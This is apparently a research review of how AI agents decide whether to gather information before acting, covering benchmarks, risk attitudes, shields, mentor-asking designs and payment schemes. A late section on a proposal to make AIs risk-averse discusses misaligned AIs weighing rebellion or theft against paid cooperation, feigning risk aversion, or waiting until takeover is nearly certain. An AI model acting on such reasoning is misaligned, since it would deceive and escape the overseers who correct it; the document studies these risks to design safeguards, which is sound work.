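The most useful experiment would give one model several attitudes to risk and count how often it checks before acting under each. A non-exhaustive search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no such experiment. The studies it found vary what the model gives up to check, the penalty for a mistake, or the model's attitude to risk, and most measure something other than checking.

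### Asking and inspecting

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scored AI assistants on whether they ask clarifying questions. The average score was 24.2%, and twelve of the older models scored under 10%. The newest models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62.2% and 81.4%. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 66.9%, but its score dropped with almost any addition to the query, such as a word limit or a request to be helpful. A word limit hardly changes how useful a clarifying question is, so the model probably was not basing its questions on a stable estimate of the value of information.

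Other evidence suggests that agents ask too few questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews a benchmark on which ten models asked too little, and did so increasingly as a conversation went on. It also reviews one on which agents invented missing details instead of asking for them. *CaRT* (2025), which teaches agents when to stop gathering information, notes that standard models typically answer without seeking more.

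But a model can also ask too much. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, built a benchmark in which the right step depends on what the user might want. If one action is acceptable under every possible preference, the agent should act. If each preference can be met but no single action suits them all, it should ask. If the request is impossible, it should propose changing a constraint. They point out that a model can recognise its uncertainty and still ask when it should act. In Good's terms, such a question has no value, because the same act is best whatever the answer.

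An agent can also inspect a system before changing it. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) compares two ways of checking a proposed change. With ACCORD, the agent in effect tries to confirm that the change is right, while with BLACKSWAN, it writes down how the change could be wrong and then tests for those problems.

| | ACCORD | BLACKSWAN |
|---|---|---|
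| New reads per check, completed tasks | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| New reads per check, failed tasks | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Failures in which no check read the application at fault | 53.1% | 11.3% |

Having the agent try to refute the change raised task completion by 5.6 points when it stated its suspicions first, but by only 0.1 points when it did not. This result comes closest to testing whether caution makes an agent check more. An agent that focuses on what could go wrong does check more. However, the instruction changes which possibilities the agent considers without changing its attitude to risk, meaning how heavily it weighs a loss against a gain.

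The comparison sensibly counts only reads that the agent had not already made. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) warns that an agent making additional tool calls may be repeating a computation, inspecting irrelevant data or consulting the same unreliable source again.

### How agents respond to the price of a look

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) reports the most informative experiments on the penalty for gathering information. The experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in three tasks. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0. Each look multiplies the reward by a discount factor γ, so a lower γ means that each look reduces the reward more.

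In the simplest task, one of three boxes contains a prize. The model can check a box or guess, and the best plan is to check until some box has a probability above γ of containing the prize, then guess.

| What the model had | Matched the best plan | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neither probabilities nor reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |
| Reasoning only | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities only | 20% | 0.436 |
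| Both | 94% | 0.625 |

The best possible average reward was 0.649. A model without the probabilities could not have known the best plan, so its low score is unsurprising. The last row is more informative because it shows that even a small model can judge whether looking first is worthwhile when it has the probabilities and reasons about them.

In the second task, the model answers 1,000 factual questions and may retrieve documents once before each answer. Retrieval is worthwhile if γ times the chance of a correct answer afterwards is at least the chance of a correct answer without it. With reasoning switched off, the model retrieved for 97.7% of questions and largely ignored γ. With reasoning on, it retrieved for 61.4% but still adapted only weakly to γ. When Ding and colleagues also gave it a calibrated estimate of its chance of answering correctly without retrieval, it retrieved for 65.3%,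 more often when γ was higher and less often when γ was lower. Its average reward rose slightly, from 0.283 to 0.293.

In the third task, the model must read a data file whose format it does not know. It can test individual features of the format, or run its code and see whether it works. Ding and colleagues trained one version of the model by reinforcement learning on the discounted reward. Training cut the average number of tests from 2.67 to 2.13 and raised accuracy from 95.8% to 99.7%. But both before and after training, the model always tested before running any code, even when running code would have reduced the reward less. A version that also received estimated probabilities during training did adapt to the size of these reductions, and earned an average reward of 0.268 instead of 0.259.

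In two pairs of transcripts from *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), the trained agent inspected less than the untrained one in one task and more in the other. In the first task, the untrained agent inspected all 14 candidates at a total cost of 134, while the trained agent stopped after eight at a cost of 27. Both chose the same option, worth 93.29, so the untrained agent finished at −40.71 and the trained agent at 66.29. In the second task, the untrained agent spent most of its budget before it had learned what the items were worth, while the trained agent examined all eight first. Each pair is a single example, but they show why the number of inspections is a poor measure of whether an agent has improved.

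*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) also varies the cost of searching, from 0.1 to 1.5, in a simulated purchasing task. A separate policy decides when the language model searches or asks, so the results do not measure the model's own tendency to seek information.

Neither experiment that let the model choose how much information to gather varied its attitude to risk, but Ding and colleagues' question task would be a good place to try. The reward for a wrong answer is 0 whether or not the model retrieved, so retrieving cannot make the worst outcome worse. An agent with concave utility would therefore retrieve whenever a risk-neutral agent would, and sometimes when a risk-neutral agent would not. Suppose the reward for a correct answer is 1 without retrieval and γ = 0.4 with it, and 57.8% of answers after retrieval are correct, as when the model always retrieved. A risk-neutral agent retrieves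 if its chance of answering correctly without retrieval is below 23.1%. For an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) and a = 2, the threshold is 36.8%. A model that became more risk-averse in this sense should retrieve more often, and the existing set-up could measure that.

### Do language models have stable attitudes to risk?

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tested six models and 100 people on three tasks: steering a drone in wind, assigning urgency to patients, and investing money. In each task the model received information in stages, reported how risky the situation was, and chose an action on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive. Sun and colleagues fitted a curve relating the action to the reported risk, and used its average height to measure risk attitude and its slope to measure sensitivity to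 risk.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most consistent within tasks. At a similar level of reported risk, it chose its most common action 99.7% of the time, compared with 80.3% for Grok 4. Five of the six models kept the same order from most cautious to most aggressive across tasks, but Grok 4 was the most aggressive model with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. The order of the models' sensitivities also changed between tasks.

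This is reasonable evidence that some models are consistently bolder than others, but it rests on the ordering of five models after the removal of a sixth. The measure also depends on the models' own reports of danger, so if two models act identically in the same wind, the one that calls it more dangerous will appear bolder. Every model received its information automatically, so the experiment cannot show whether a model's attitude to risk is related to whether it seeks information.

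Other work finds less uniform behavior. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) had models play a poker-like game and raised the cost of entering each hand. Most models entered fewer hands, but they adapted in different ways. One still entered uncertain hands relatively often but cut back more sharply on raising the stakes.

Instructions about risk do not always have the intended effect either. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) told models to be risk-averse or risk-seeking when they set the minimum price in an auction. Risk-seeking instructions raised the price, but risk-averse instructions left it close to what the models chose with no instruction. The paper takes this to mean that models are conservative by default, but the risk-averse instruction may also have had little effect.

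The label "risk-averse" can also be misleading. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), the prompt for the "risk-averse" persona describes the best choice as the one with "the highest average payoff", which is risk neutrality. Any study of how risk aversion affects information gathering would first have to confirm, with simple gambles, that its prompt had made the model risk-averse.

### Changing the penalty for a mistake

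A more direct approach is to tell the model the penalty for a mistake. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) prompted 11 frontier models with scoring rules under which a correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost up to 100. With a penalty of λ, a risk-neutral model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds λ ÷ (1 + λ), which is 99.0% for a penalty of 100.

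*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) varies the reward as well as the penalty in multiple-choice questions. If refusing scores 0, a risk-neutral model should answer when its expected score from answering is above 0 and refuse when it is below 0.

| Correct answer | Wrong answer | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 | 88.9% |
| 1 | −4 | 80.0% |
| 4 | −1 | 20.0% |
| 8 | −1 | 11.1% |

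A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so the model should never refuse in the last two settings.

These designs test whether a model's willingness to act depends on the stakes, but not whether it gathers information first, because it can only answer or decline. They also cannot distinguish risk aversion from low confidence using the model's answers alone. If the threshold for answering is 80% and a model declines a question it would get right 85% of the time, it may be risk-averse or it may underestimate its chance of being right.

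Models can be trained to make the same calculation. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses problems in which a model must act or hold, given the probability of an event and the losses from a false alarm and a miss. In one example, the probability is 30%, and the loss is 20 for a false alarm and 80 for a miss. The expected loss is 0.7 × 20 = 14 for acting and 0.3 × 80 = 24 for holding, so the model should act. Some problems leave out one or both losses, and the model must identify what is missing. An agent needs that skill to ask a useful question, but deciding whether the missing information is worth getting is harder.

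A model can become more willing to act without getting better at telling when it should. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) separates these two changes using steering, an intervention that pushes a model towards one kind of output. In one test of Qwen3-8B, the correct response was to call a software tool in 300 cases and to make no call in another 300, where a detail was missing or no tool fitted. Steering increased correct calls from 244 to 251 and wrong calls from 90 to 110, so accuracy fell from 75.7% to 73.5%. An intervention that made the model more cautious could prevent mistakes only by also preventing correct actions. Some of the calls gathered information, such as a flight's status, so a model that is more willing to act is not always less willing to check first.

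These experiments train agents to optimize an average, either of discounted reward (Ding and colleagues) or of error cost (the act-or-hold problems). Researchers have proposed training language models to be risk-averse, but the search found no test of whether this changes how much information the models gather before acting.

### Risk attitudes that nobody specified

An agent can behave as if it were risk-averse or risk-seeking even when its designer asks only for the highest average reward. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a survival bandit. The agent starts with a budget b and makes repeated choices. Each choice yields a reward R that raises or lowers the budget, and the process ends if the budget reaches zero.

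This limit has two opposing effects on the value of an act:

value = E[max(−b, R)] + expected value of later rounds, if the agent survives

The first term makes dangerous acts more attractive because it caps the agent's loss at its remaining budget, while the second makes safe acts more attractive because it disappears if the budget runs out. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a large enough budget chooses the act with the highest average reward. An agent with a small budget tends to protect its survival when many rounds remain and to gamble when few remain.

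Their example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's satisfaction. If satisfaction runs out, the user leaves.

| Response | Possible rewards | Average | Average with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

With a budget of 10 and one round left, the assistant gives the very detailed answer, because its budget caps the possible loss of 100 at 10. Increasing that loss to 1,000 would not change its choice. With a small budget and a long conversation ahead, it asks for more detail. Once its budget is above 20 and enough rounds remain, it gives the moderate answer.

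In this model, though, the assistant learns nothing by asking. It asks because asking never drives the user away, and it would behave the same if it ignored the reply. Its questions are therefore not evidence that scarcity made it gather information.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave five language models a game with a starting budget of $1. In each round, the player takes a sure $1 or flips a coin to win or lose $10. With three rounds, starting with the coin gives a slightly higher average final budget ($6.88 versus $6.50), because a player with $1 can lose only that $1. Three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3) chose the coin, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash took the sure dollar. When told to answer quickly, the reasoning models also took the sure dollar. With ten rounds, the sure dollar is the better choice, and all five models took it.

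The paper describes this test as qualitative, and the transcripts give another reason for caution. In the three-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly capped its losses at its remaining budget. In the ten-round game, it made the right choice, but it counted the full $10 loss in the last round, so its calculation ignored the effect under study. The test shows that a model's apparent attitude to risk can depend on how long it reasons. It doesn't measure whether a model gathers information before acting, because the model already knows all the odds.

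### Keeping a belief or predicting danger

An ideal agent in a POMDP chooses its actions from its belief, whereas a language model works from the full text history. Two histories that give the same belief, such as "left" and "left, right, left" in the tiger problem, are different texts and may lead a language model to different actions. In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) attribute agents' early commitment on ambiguous evidence to this. They add a separate program that computes the belief by Bayes' rule and shows the language model only the result. They report better returns, calibration and consistency on the tiger problem and a simulated cyberattack. The program needs a correct model of the problem, which is rarely available outside such tests.

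Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, take the opposite route and do without a belief. Their controller, which is not a language model, uses a short window of recent observations and actions to predict the probability ρ that each available action will soon cause a safety violation. It also has several learned estimates of each action's value, and combines the highest and the lowest:

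gated value = (1 − ρ) × highest estimate + ρ × lowest estimate

If the estimates for an action range from 4 to 10, its gated value is 9.4 at a risk of 10% and 8.8 at a risk of 20%. The controller then excludes every action whose risk exceeds a limit (25% by default) and takes the remaining action with the highest gated value. If every action exceeds the limit, it takes the least risky one.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients with diabetes. The controller receives glucose readings but no data on meals or the delayed effects of insulin.

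| Controller | Adults: time in healthy range | Adults: time too low | Adolescents: time in healthy range | Adolescents: time too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk gating | 82.0% | 4.2% | 71.6% | 11.2% |
| Planner with a belief | 74.4% | 11.6% | 56.9% | 10.0% |
| PID (a standard feedback controller) | 80.4% | 9.7% | 66.6% | 20.3% |
| Safe-PPO (safe reinforcement learning) | 76.0% | 1.9% | 66.3% | 13.3% |

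Risk gating kept glucose in range for longest and took about a tenth of the belief-based planner's computing time, but the figures for low glucose show that it was not always the safest. Results varied widely between the ten virtual patients, with standard deviations of at least 12 points for risk gating's time in range, so its small lead over PID in adults is weak evidence that it works better. In a simulated navigation task, risk gating had a safety cost of 36.93, compared with 109.87 for ordinary reinforcement learning, but it also earned less reward, 5.39 compared with 11.37.

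The agent receives observations automatically in all these tasks, so the results cannot show whether gating makes an agent gather information. The tiger problem suggests that it sometimes would. If ρ is the chance of opening the tiger's door, a limit of 25% forces the agent to listen at first, because each door carries a 50% risk. The agent may open a door after a lead of one, when the risk is 15%. A limit of 10% would require a lead of two, and a limit of 1% a lead of three. But if the agent could also leave, the filter would allow both leaving and listening, and the agent would choose between them based on its learned values. Like the rule for the plant operator, the filter limits danger given what the controller currently knows, so it could give a controller a similar reason to avoid bad news.

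### Three reasons for not checking

An agent that acts without checking may undervalue information, be overconfident, or have learned to act quickly because training rewarded speed. The behaviour looks the same in each case, but each cause would need a different fix.

| Explanation | What should make the agent look more |
|---|---|
| Low value on information | Worse consequences for mistakes, or cheaper looks |
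| Misplaced confidence | Accurate probabilities |
| Training that rewards speed | Training that charges less for looking |

The evidence is clearest for misplaced confidence. Before Ding and colleagues corrected it, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence in its factual answers differed from its actual accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. Only 22.6% of its unaided answers were correct, so most of this error must have been overconfidence. Correcting the stated confidence made the model's retrieval more sensitive to price. But when the model did not reason, it retrieved for almost every question, so its stated confidence did not always determine whether it retrieved.

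The evidence that agents place a low value on information is weaker. In the data-file task the model tested too readily, and one untrained agent in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* paid for far more inspections than it needed. These agents seem to have trouble comparing the value of a check with its price, which can lead them to check too much as easily as too little.

Some training rewards speed. *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward with a term that discourages tool calls to save money and time. The paper argues that a uniform penalty can be a poor choice for a model that already knows some of the answers, and replaces it with one aimed at avoidable searches. A penalty like this teaches the agent how much checking is worthwhile given the harm mistakes do in training. If mistakes do more harm in use, the agent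 will have learned to check too little. None of these experiments isolates this effect by training otherwise identical models with different penalties and then testing them under the same one.

A model may also fail to act on information it already has. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, estimated the beliefs and preferences of gpt-oss-20b, an open model, over 3,194 moves in a small grid world. They split the expected loss from each move into the value of perfect information, given the model's estimated belief, and the belief-action gap, which is the loss from not choosing the best move under that belief. The gap accounted for 0.467 of a total loss of 0.681 before the model reasoned, and 0.268 of 0.582 afterwards. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

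More information would not fix that kind of error. But the estimates are rough, because the fitted preferences predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. The model could also see the whole grid, so it never had to decide whether to look.

What a risk-averse objective could achieve depends on which explanation is right. In the one-look problem, an agent with a = 0.1 that correctly puts the chance of success at 70% will give up at most 5.84 for a perfect look. If it is overconfident and puts the chance at 99%, it will give up at most 0.45, less than the 3.00 that a risk-neutral agent with the correct belief would give up.

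## Designing agents that monitor their surroundings

Besides making an agent risk-averse, a designer can get it to check before it acts by rewarding it for becoming less uncertain, blocking it from acting on weak evidence, or giving it someone to ask. The one-look problem, in which a project gains 10 with probability 0.7 and loses 10 otherwise, is enough to compare most of these designs.

### Choosing a level of risk aversion

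With CARA utility, the designer controls one number, the risk aversion a. As a rises, the maximum fee the agent will pay for a perfect look first rises and then falls, so only some values of a make the agent look. The table shows these values for several fees.

| Fee for the look | Accepts without looking | Looks | Declines without looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Never | a below 0.60 | a above 0.60 |
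| 4 | a below 0.03 | a from 0.03 to 0.26 | a above 0.26 |
| 5 | a below 0.057 | a from 0.057 to 0.169 | a above 0.169 |
| 6 | a below 0.084 | a from 0.084 to 0.087 | a above 0.087 |
| 7 | a below 0.085 | Never | a above 0.085 |

With a fee of 4, the top of the range is about nine times the bottom, which leaves a designer plenty of room for error, but a fee of 6 would leave almost none.

The right value of a also depends on the stakes, because a CARA agent's choices depend on a multiplied by the amounts involved. Multiplying the gain, the loss and the fee by ten divides both ends of the range by ten. An agent with a = 0.1 therefore behaves in three different ways as the stakes grow.

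| Possible gain or loss | Fee for the look | What the agent with a = 0.1 does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | Accepts without looking |
| 10 | 4 | Looks |
| 100 | 40 | Declines without looking |

Skipping the check is sensible on the smallest project. But on the largest one, the agent rejects a plan that would earn 30 on average, because it might pay 40 for the check and then get a bad result.

A risk-averse objective works best when the agent makes many similar decisions with known stakes, or when it can't decline, as in the original tiger problem. It also depends on accurate beliefs, since an overconfident agent will give up little reward to check, even if its risk-aversion parameter a is well chosen.

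### Rewarding the agent for reducing uncertainty

A belief-dependent reward depends on the agent's belief as well as on the hidden state and the action, so a designer can use it to pay the agent for learning. A common version is

reward = payoff + λ × (entropy before the look − entropy after it)

where λ sets how much the agent earns for each unit of uncertainty it removes. If we measure entropy in bits, a fair coin flip has one bit, and the agent's initial belief about the project has 0.88 bits. A perfect look removes all of it.

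A risk-neutral agent will normally accept a fee of up to 3 for this look. With λ = 1.2, it also earns a bonus of 1.06, so it will accept a fee of 4. The bonus corrects the agent's reluctance to look, but rewards learning whether or not the agent needs what it learns.

Suppose the agent can also learn the results of ten coin flips in another room. The flips have nothing to do with the project, but their results contain ten bits of information, so the agent will pay up to 12 to learn them, about three times what it will pay to find out about the project.

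The designer can prevent this by counting only uncertainty about the project, but the agent will still give up value for useless looks. A look that is correct 65% of the time never changes a risk-neutral agent's choice, but it removes 0.056 bits of uncertainty on average, so the agent will give up as much as 0.07 for it. The bonus also does not depend on the stakes. If the project could gain or lose only 0.1, the agent would give up as much as 1.09 to check it, more than ten times the most it could lose.

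An agent may even create uncertainty in order to remove it. The order of a well-shuffled deck of cards contains about 226 bits, so an agent with λ = 1.2 could earn about 271 each time it shuffled a deck and looked through it. Charging the agent for increases in entropy solves this, because each shuffle then loses as much as the next look earns. (With discounting, the two would not cancel exactly.)

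If the agent learns how to form its beliefs instead of following Bayes' rule, it can earn the bonus by becoming overconfident, since a confident belief has low entropy even when it is wrong. The designer could reward accuracy instead, using something like the Brier score, but this requires someone to find out the truth eventually.

Belief-dependent rewards are most useful when the goal is to know something, as when a robot maps a mine or tracks an animal. They also help when a designer can't predict which later decisions will need the information. If the agent gathers information for one known decision, it is usually better to describe that decision accurately and let the planner work out what the information is worth.

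### Shields and required checks

A shield is a separate program that blocks any action that breaks a safety rule, whatever the agent's objective. Liu and colleagues' limit on predicted risk is one example. In the one-look problem, suppose a shield blocks the agent from accepting the project unless the chance of success is at least 90%. The chance starts at 70%, so the agent can no longer accept without looking.

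Without a look, a risk-neutral agent would have accepted, but the shield makes it decline and get 0, so a perfect look is worth 7 to it instead of 3. That is more than a look is worth to any CARA agent without a shield, although the shield leaves the agent's attitude to risk unchanged. With a fee of 4, every agent with *a* below 0.26 now looks, including the risk-neutral one. Agents with a higher *a* still decline without looking, because the shield blocks actions but does not require any.

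A required check forces the agent to look before it either accepts or declines. The table compares the designs when the look costs 4.

| Design | a = 0 | a = 0.1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARA objective alone | Accepts without looking | Looks | Declines without looking |
| Bonus of 1.2 per bit | Looks | Looks | Declines without looking |
| Shield at 90% | Looks | Looks | Declines without looking |
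| Required check | Looks | Looks | Looks |

The required check is the only design here that works at every level of risk aversion. It also works if the agent is overconfident, unlike a shield that relies on the agent's own estimate. If the agent puts the chance of success at 99%, that shield will let it accept without looking.

The disadvantage is that the agent has to check, and so earns less, even when it hardly needs to. If the chance of success really is 99%, accepting at once earns 9.8 on average and checking first earns 5.9. Checking may still be worthwhile if mistakes also harm people whose losses the agent's objective leaves out, or if nobody trusts the agent's estimates. Requiring a check also doesn't ensure that it is useful, because the agent may choose the easiest check that satisfies the rule, or ignore the result. When agents using ACCORD failed, for example, their checks had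 often missed the application at fault.

A shield can also discourage looking if its limit is too low. Suppose the shield requires only a 60% chance of success, so the agent may accept the project without looking. If the agent takes a free look that is correct 65% of the time, a bad result would lower the chance to 56%, and the shield would block the project. A risk-neutral agent would still accept the project at 56%, so it is better off not looking. The plant operator had the same reason to avoid learning about faults. A limit encourages looking only if it blocks the action the agent would take without information, which is hard to arrange when one limit covers many decisions.

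### Asking a mentor

An agent can ask someone who knows how to act safely instead of inspecting the world itself. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) design an agent that can hand any decision to a mentor, which may be a human or a policy known to be safe.

The agent has many models of how the world might work, each with a probability. It keeps the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models. A higher β makes the agent more pessimistic because it considers more models.

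To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent picks one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities. It calculates X, the value of letting that mentor act in that world, and compares it with Y, the worst-case value of its own best policy. Both are between 0 and 1. The agent asks the mentor when X exceeds Y by more than a random positive amount, or when Y is 0.

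Suppose X is 0.9, Y is 0.5, and the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The agent has a 20% chance of asking. If a higher β lowers Y to 0.1, that chance rises to 40%. With the same history, a higher β can never make this agent less likely to ask, because adding models cannot raise the worst case.

A CARA agent stops looking once it becomes too cautious, because it is as cautious about looking as it is about acting. Cohen and Hutter's agent differs because it is pessimistic only about acting alone. It values its own plan by the worst case, but it values the mentor's policy using a model drawn from its ordinary beliefs.

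Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened, including accidents the designers did not think of. For any such event, within certain computational limits, one of the agent's models matches the real world until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Since no earlier observation can distinguish this model from the truth, the agent keeps it if β is high enough, and causing the event then has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor.

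The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time by its own action is at least

1 − (1 − β) ÷ w

where w is the probability the agent initially gives to the model that predicts zero reward after the event. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter note that a period in which the mentor makes every decision could make the requirement easier to meet, because the agent would start with better beliefs.

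They also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. These results assume that the agent's models include both the true world and the mentor's true policy. There is no practical algorithm for the agent unless the set of models is very simple. The performance results also do not include a limit on how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level.

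In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), an agent sees an input in each round and either acts or asks a mentor, whose action is then used. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round. The agent never sees the payoffs, and the method uses no probabilities over models. The agent's regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round minus its own.

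The paper first shows that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor falls to zero, the agent's expected regret can approach 1 as the number of rounds grows. This means the agent can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections, each with its own correct action, so asking about one section reveals nothing about the others. For example, if there are 10,000 sections and the agent asks 1,000 times over a million rounds, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. Even if a wrong guess adds at most 0.005 percentage points to that round's risk of catastrophe, the agent has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe over the million rounds.

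The second result is positive, but it needs more assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a class that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn. The mentor's action for one input must also be almost as safe for a nearby input as the action the mentor would take there. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization.

The algorithm usually follows a policy that has agreed with the mentor's past answers. It asks the mentor at random in a small share of rounds, and also whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is considering. Expected regret and the share of rounds spent asking then both approach zero.

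How quickly this happens depends on n, the number of dimensions that describe an input. Over T rounds, the bound on regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the bound on the share of rounds spent asking shrinks like T^(−1/(4n+2)). The table gives these factors for a million rounds, leaving out the constants and logarithmic terms in the full bounds.

| Dimensions | Factor for regret | Factor for the share of rounds spent asking | Rounds needed to halve the regret factor |
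|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 8 times as many |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 32 times as many |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 2.1 million times as many |

With ten dimensions, the guarantee is too weak to be much use in practice, although an agent might do better than the worst case.

This agent maximises its probability of avoiding catastrophe, so it is not risk-averse in the sense of CARA or CVaR. It asks because an input is unfamiliar. A designer can therefore get an agent to check unfamiliar situations without changing its attitude to risk, provided the agent can tell which situations are unfamiliar.

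Both designs are only as safe as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI for a high-stakes task if no mentor is safe enough. In both models, the mentor can also act immediately, before anything can go wrong, which a busy human supervisor may be unable to do.

It can be safer for an agent to ask its mentor "what would you do?" than "is my plan safe?" Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who monitors an agent may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never choose those actions.

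### Risk aversion over the agent's own resources

Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose a different use of risk aversion in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They want AI companies to train AIs to be risk-averse about resources the AIs control, such as money and computing power. Such an AI would prefer a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. The aim is to make it possible to pay a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, to cooperate instead of trying to take control.

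In their main example, the AI has CARA utility with a = 0.01 per dollar. It thinks a rebellion would have a 50% chance of success and that people would keep a promise to pay it with probability 51%. CARA utility can never exceed 1, however much the AI gains, so the rebellion is worth at most 0.5. A promised payment of x dollars is worth more than that if

0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5

This holds when x is above about $393. If the AI discounts future pay at 10% a year, that comes to about 10 cents a day. A risk-neutral AI with the same chance of success would want more than half the universe, even if it were certain to be paid.

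Forethought gives four reasons for choosing CARA:

- Its upper limit means that no prize, however large, can make up for too low a chance of success.
- The AI does not become bolder as it gets richer.
- Trainers can tell whether a choice was correct without knowing how much wealth the AI thinks it has.
- CARA agents maximise expected utility, so a clever AI has less reason to abandon this attitude than it would have with Buchak's rule.

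The last point affects information gathering, though the proposal does not mention this. By Good's theorem, an AI with CARA utility would never refuse free information, while an AI that followed Buchak's rule might.

The AI can also be too risk-averse to cooperate. In Forethought's example, it can either try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. It cooperates when its risk-aversion parameter a is 0.01, but would steal if a were above about 0.07. Lower values of a can still work, but the necessary payment rises to about $3.94 million when a = 0.000001.

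Critics doubt that risk aversion learned from small gambles in training would carry over to a real chance of taking control. A misaligned AI might also pretend to be risk-averse. Forethought replies that risk aversion is simple to describe and easy to reward accurately, and that developers could train on prizes below $1,000, then test on prizes of up to $100,000. It cites early experiments in which risk aversion carried over substantially but imperfectly to far higher stakes. This seems to be the most important disagreement, and no experiment can safely offer an AI a real chance to take over.

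Another objection is that cautious AIs may wait. A risk-neutral AI might rebel early, fail, and give people clear evidence of the danger, whereas a risk-averse one might cooperate until it was almost certain to win. Forethought accepts that its plan would not restrain extremely powerful AIs. It hopes that earlier, weaker ones would reveal their misalignment and do useful safety research for pay. Critics respond that payment can only buy work people can judge. Forethought suggests delaying some payments until people can judge the work, and auditing parts of it in depth.

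The proposal's main text and appendices do not discuss whether these AIs would gather information before acting. There is little reason to expect that they generally would, because an AI can be risk-averse about its own money but careless with a user's. If it earns a fixed wage whether or not the task succeeds, its risk aversion gives it no reason to gather information first.

Suppose a user's project gains $10,000 with probability 0.7 and otherwise loses $10,000, and learning the outcome with certainty beforehand costs $4,000. The AI has risk aversion a = 0.01 per dollar and takes a fixed share of any gain, any loss and the fee.

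| AI's share | AI's own gain or loss from the project | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 | Accepts without looking |
| 1% | $100 | Looks |
| 10% | $1,000 | Declines without looking |

The AI looks only if its share is between about 0.3% and 2.6%. Adding a fixed wage doesn't change this range, because a CARA agent's choices don't depend on its wealth. The payment scheme therefore determines how carefully the AI treats the user's money. Forethought makes a similar point about hedge funds, which design traders' pay so that people who are cautious with their own money take more risk with the fund's.

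One of the proposed training methods separates the two kinds of caution completely. Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning pays the AI according to the reward it earns in training. For a single step that starts with no wealth, the payment is

payment = −(1/a) × ln(1 − β × reward)

where β here is a scale that the trainer chooses. With a = 0.01 and β = 0.5, a reward of 0.5 earns about $29 and a reward of 1 earns about $69. The larger payment makes up exactly for the AI's falling interest in extra money, so its utility rises in proportion to the reward. As a result, the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest expected utility. If the original reward does not favour checking, this training will not favour it either.

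### Matching the user's attitude to risk

Users differ in how much risk they want an agent to take for them. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, an overview of three papers, argues that matching this preference is a central part of aligning an agent with its user. It considers learning users' risk attitudes by imitating their choices, prompting, or modelling their preferences. It warns that some ways of collecting the data are much more reliable than others.

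Calibration also changes how much an agent should check. In the one-look problem with a fee of 4, an agent should accept without looking if its user is risk-neutral, look first if the user has a = 0.1, and decline if the user has a = 0.5. If the agent wrongly treats the user with a = 0.1 as risk-neutral, it accepts without looking, which is as bad for that user as losing about 2.5 for certain. If it wrongly treats this user as having a = 0.5, it declines, which is as bad as losing about 1.8 for certain.

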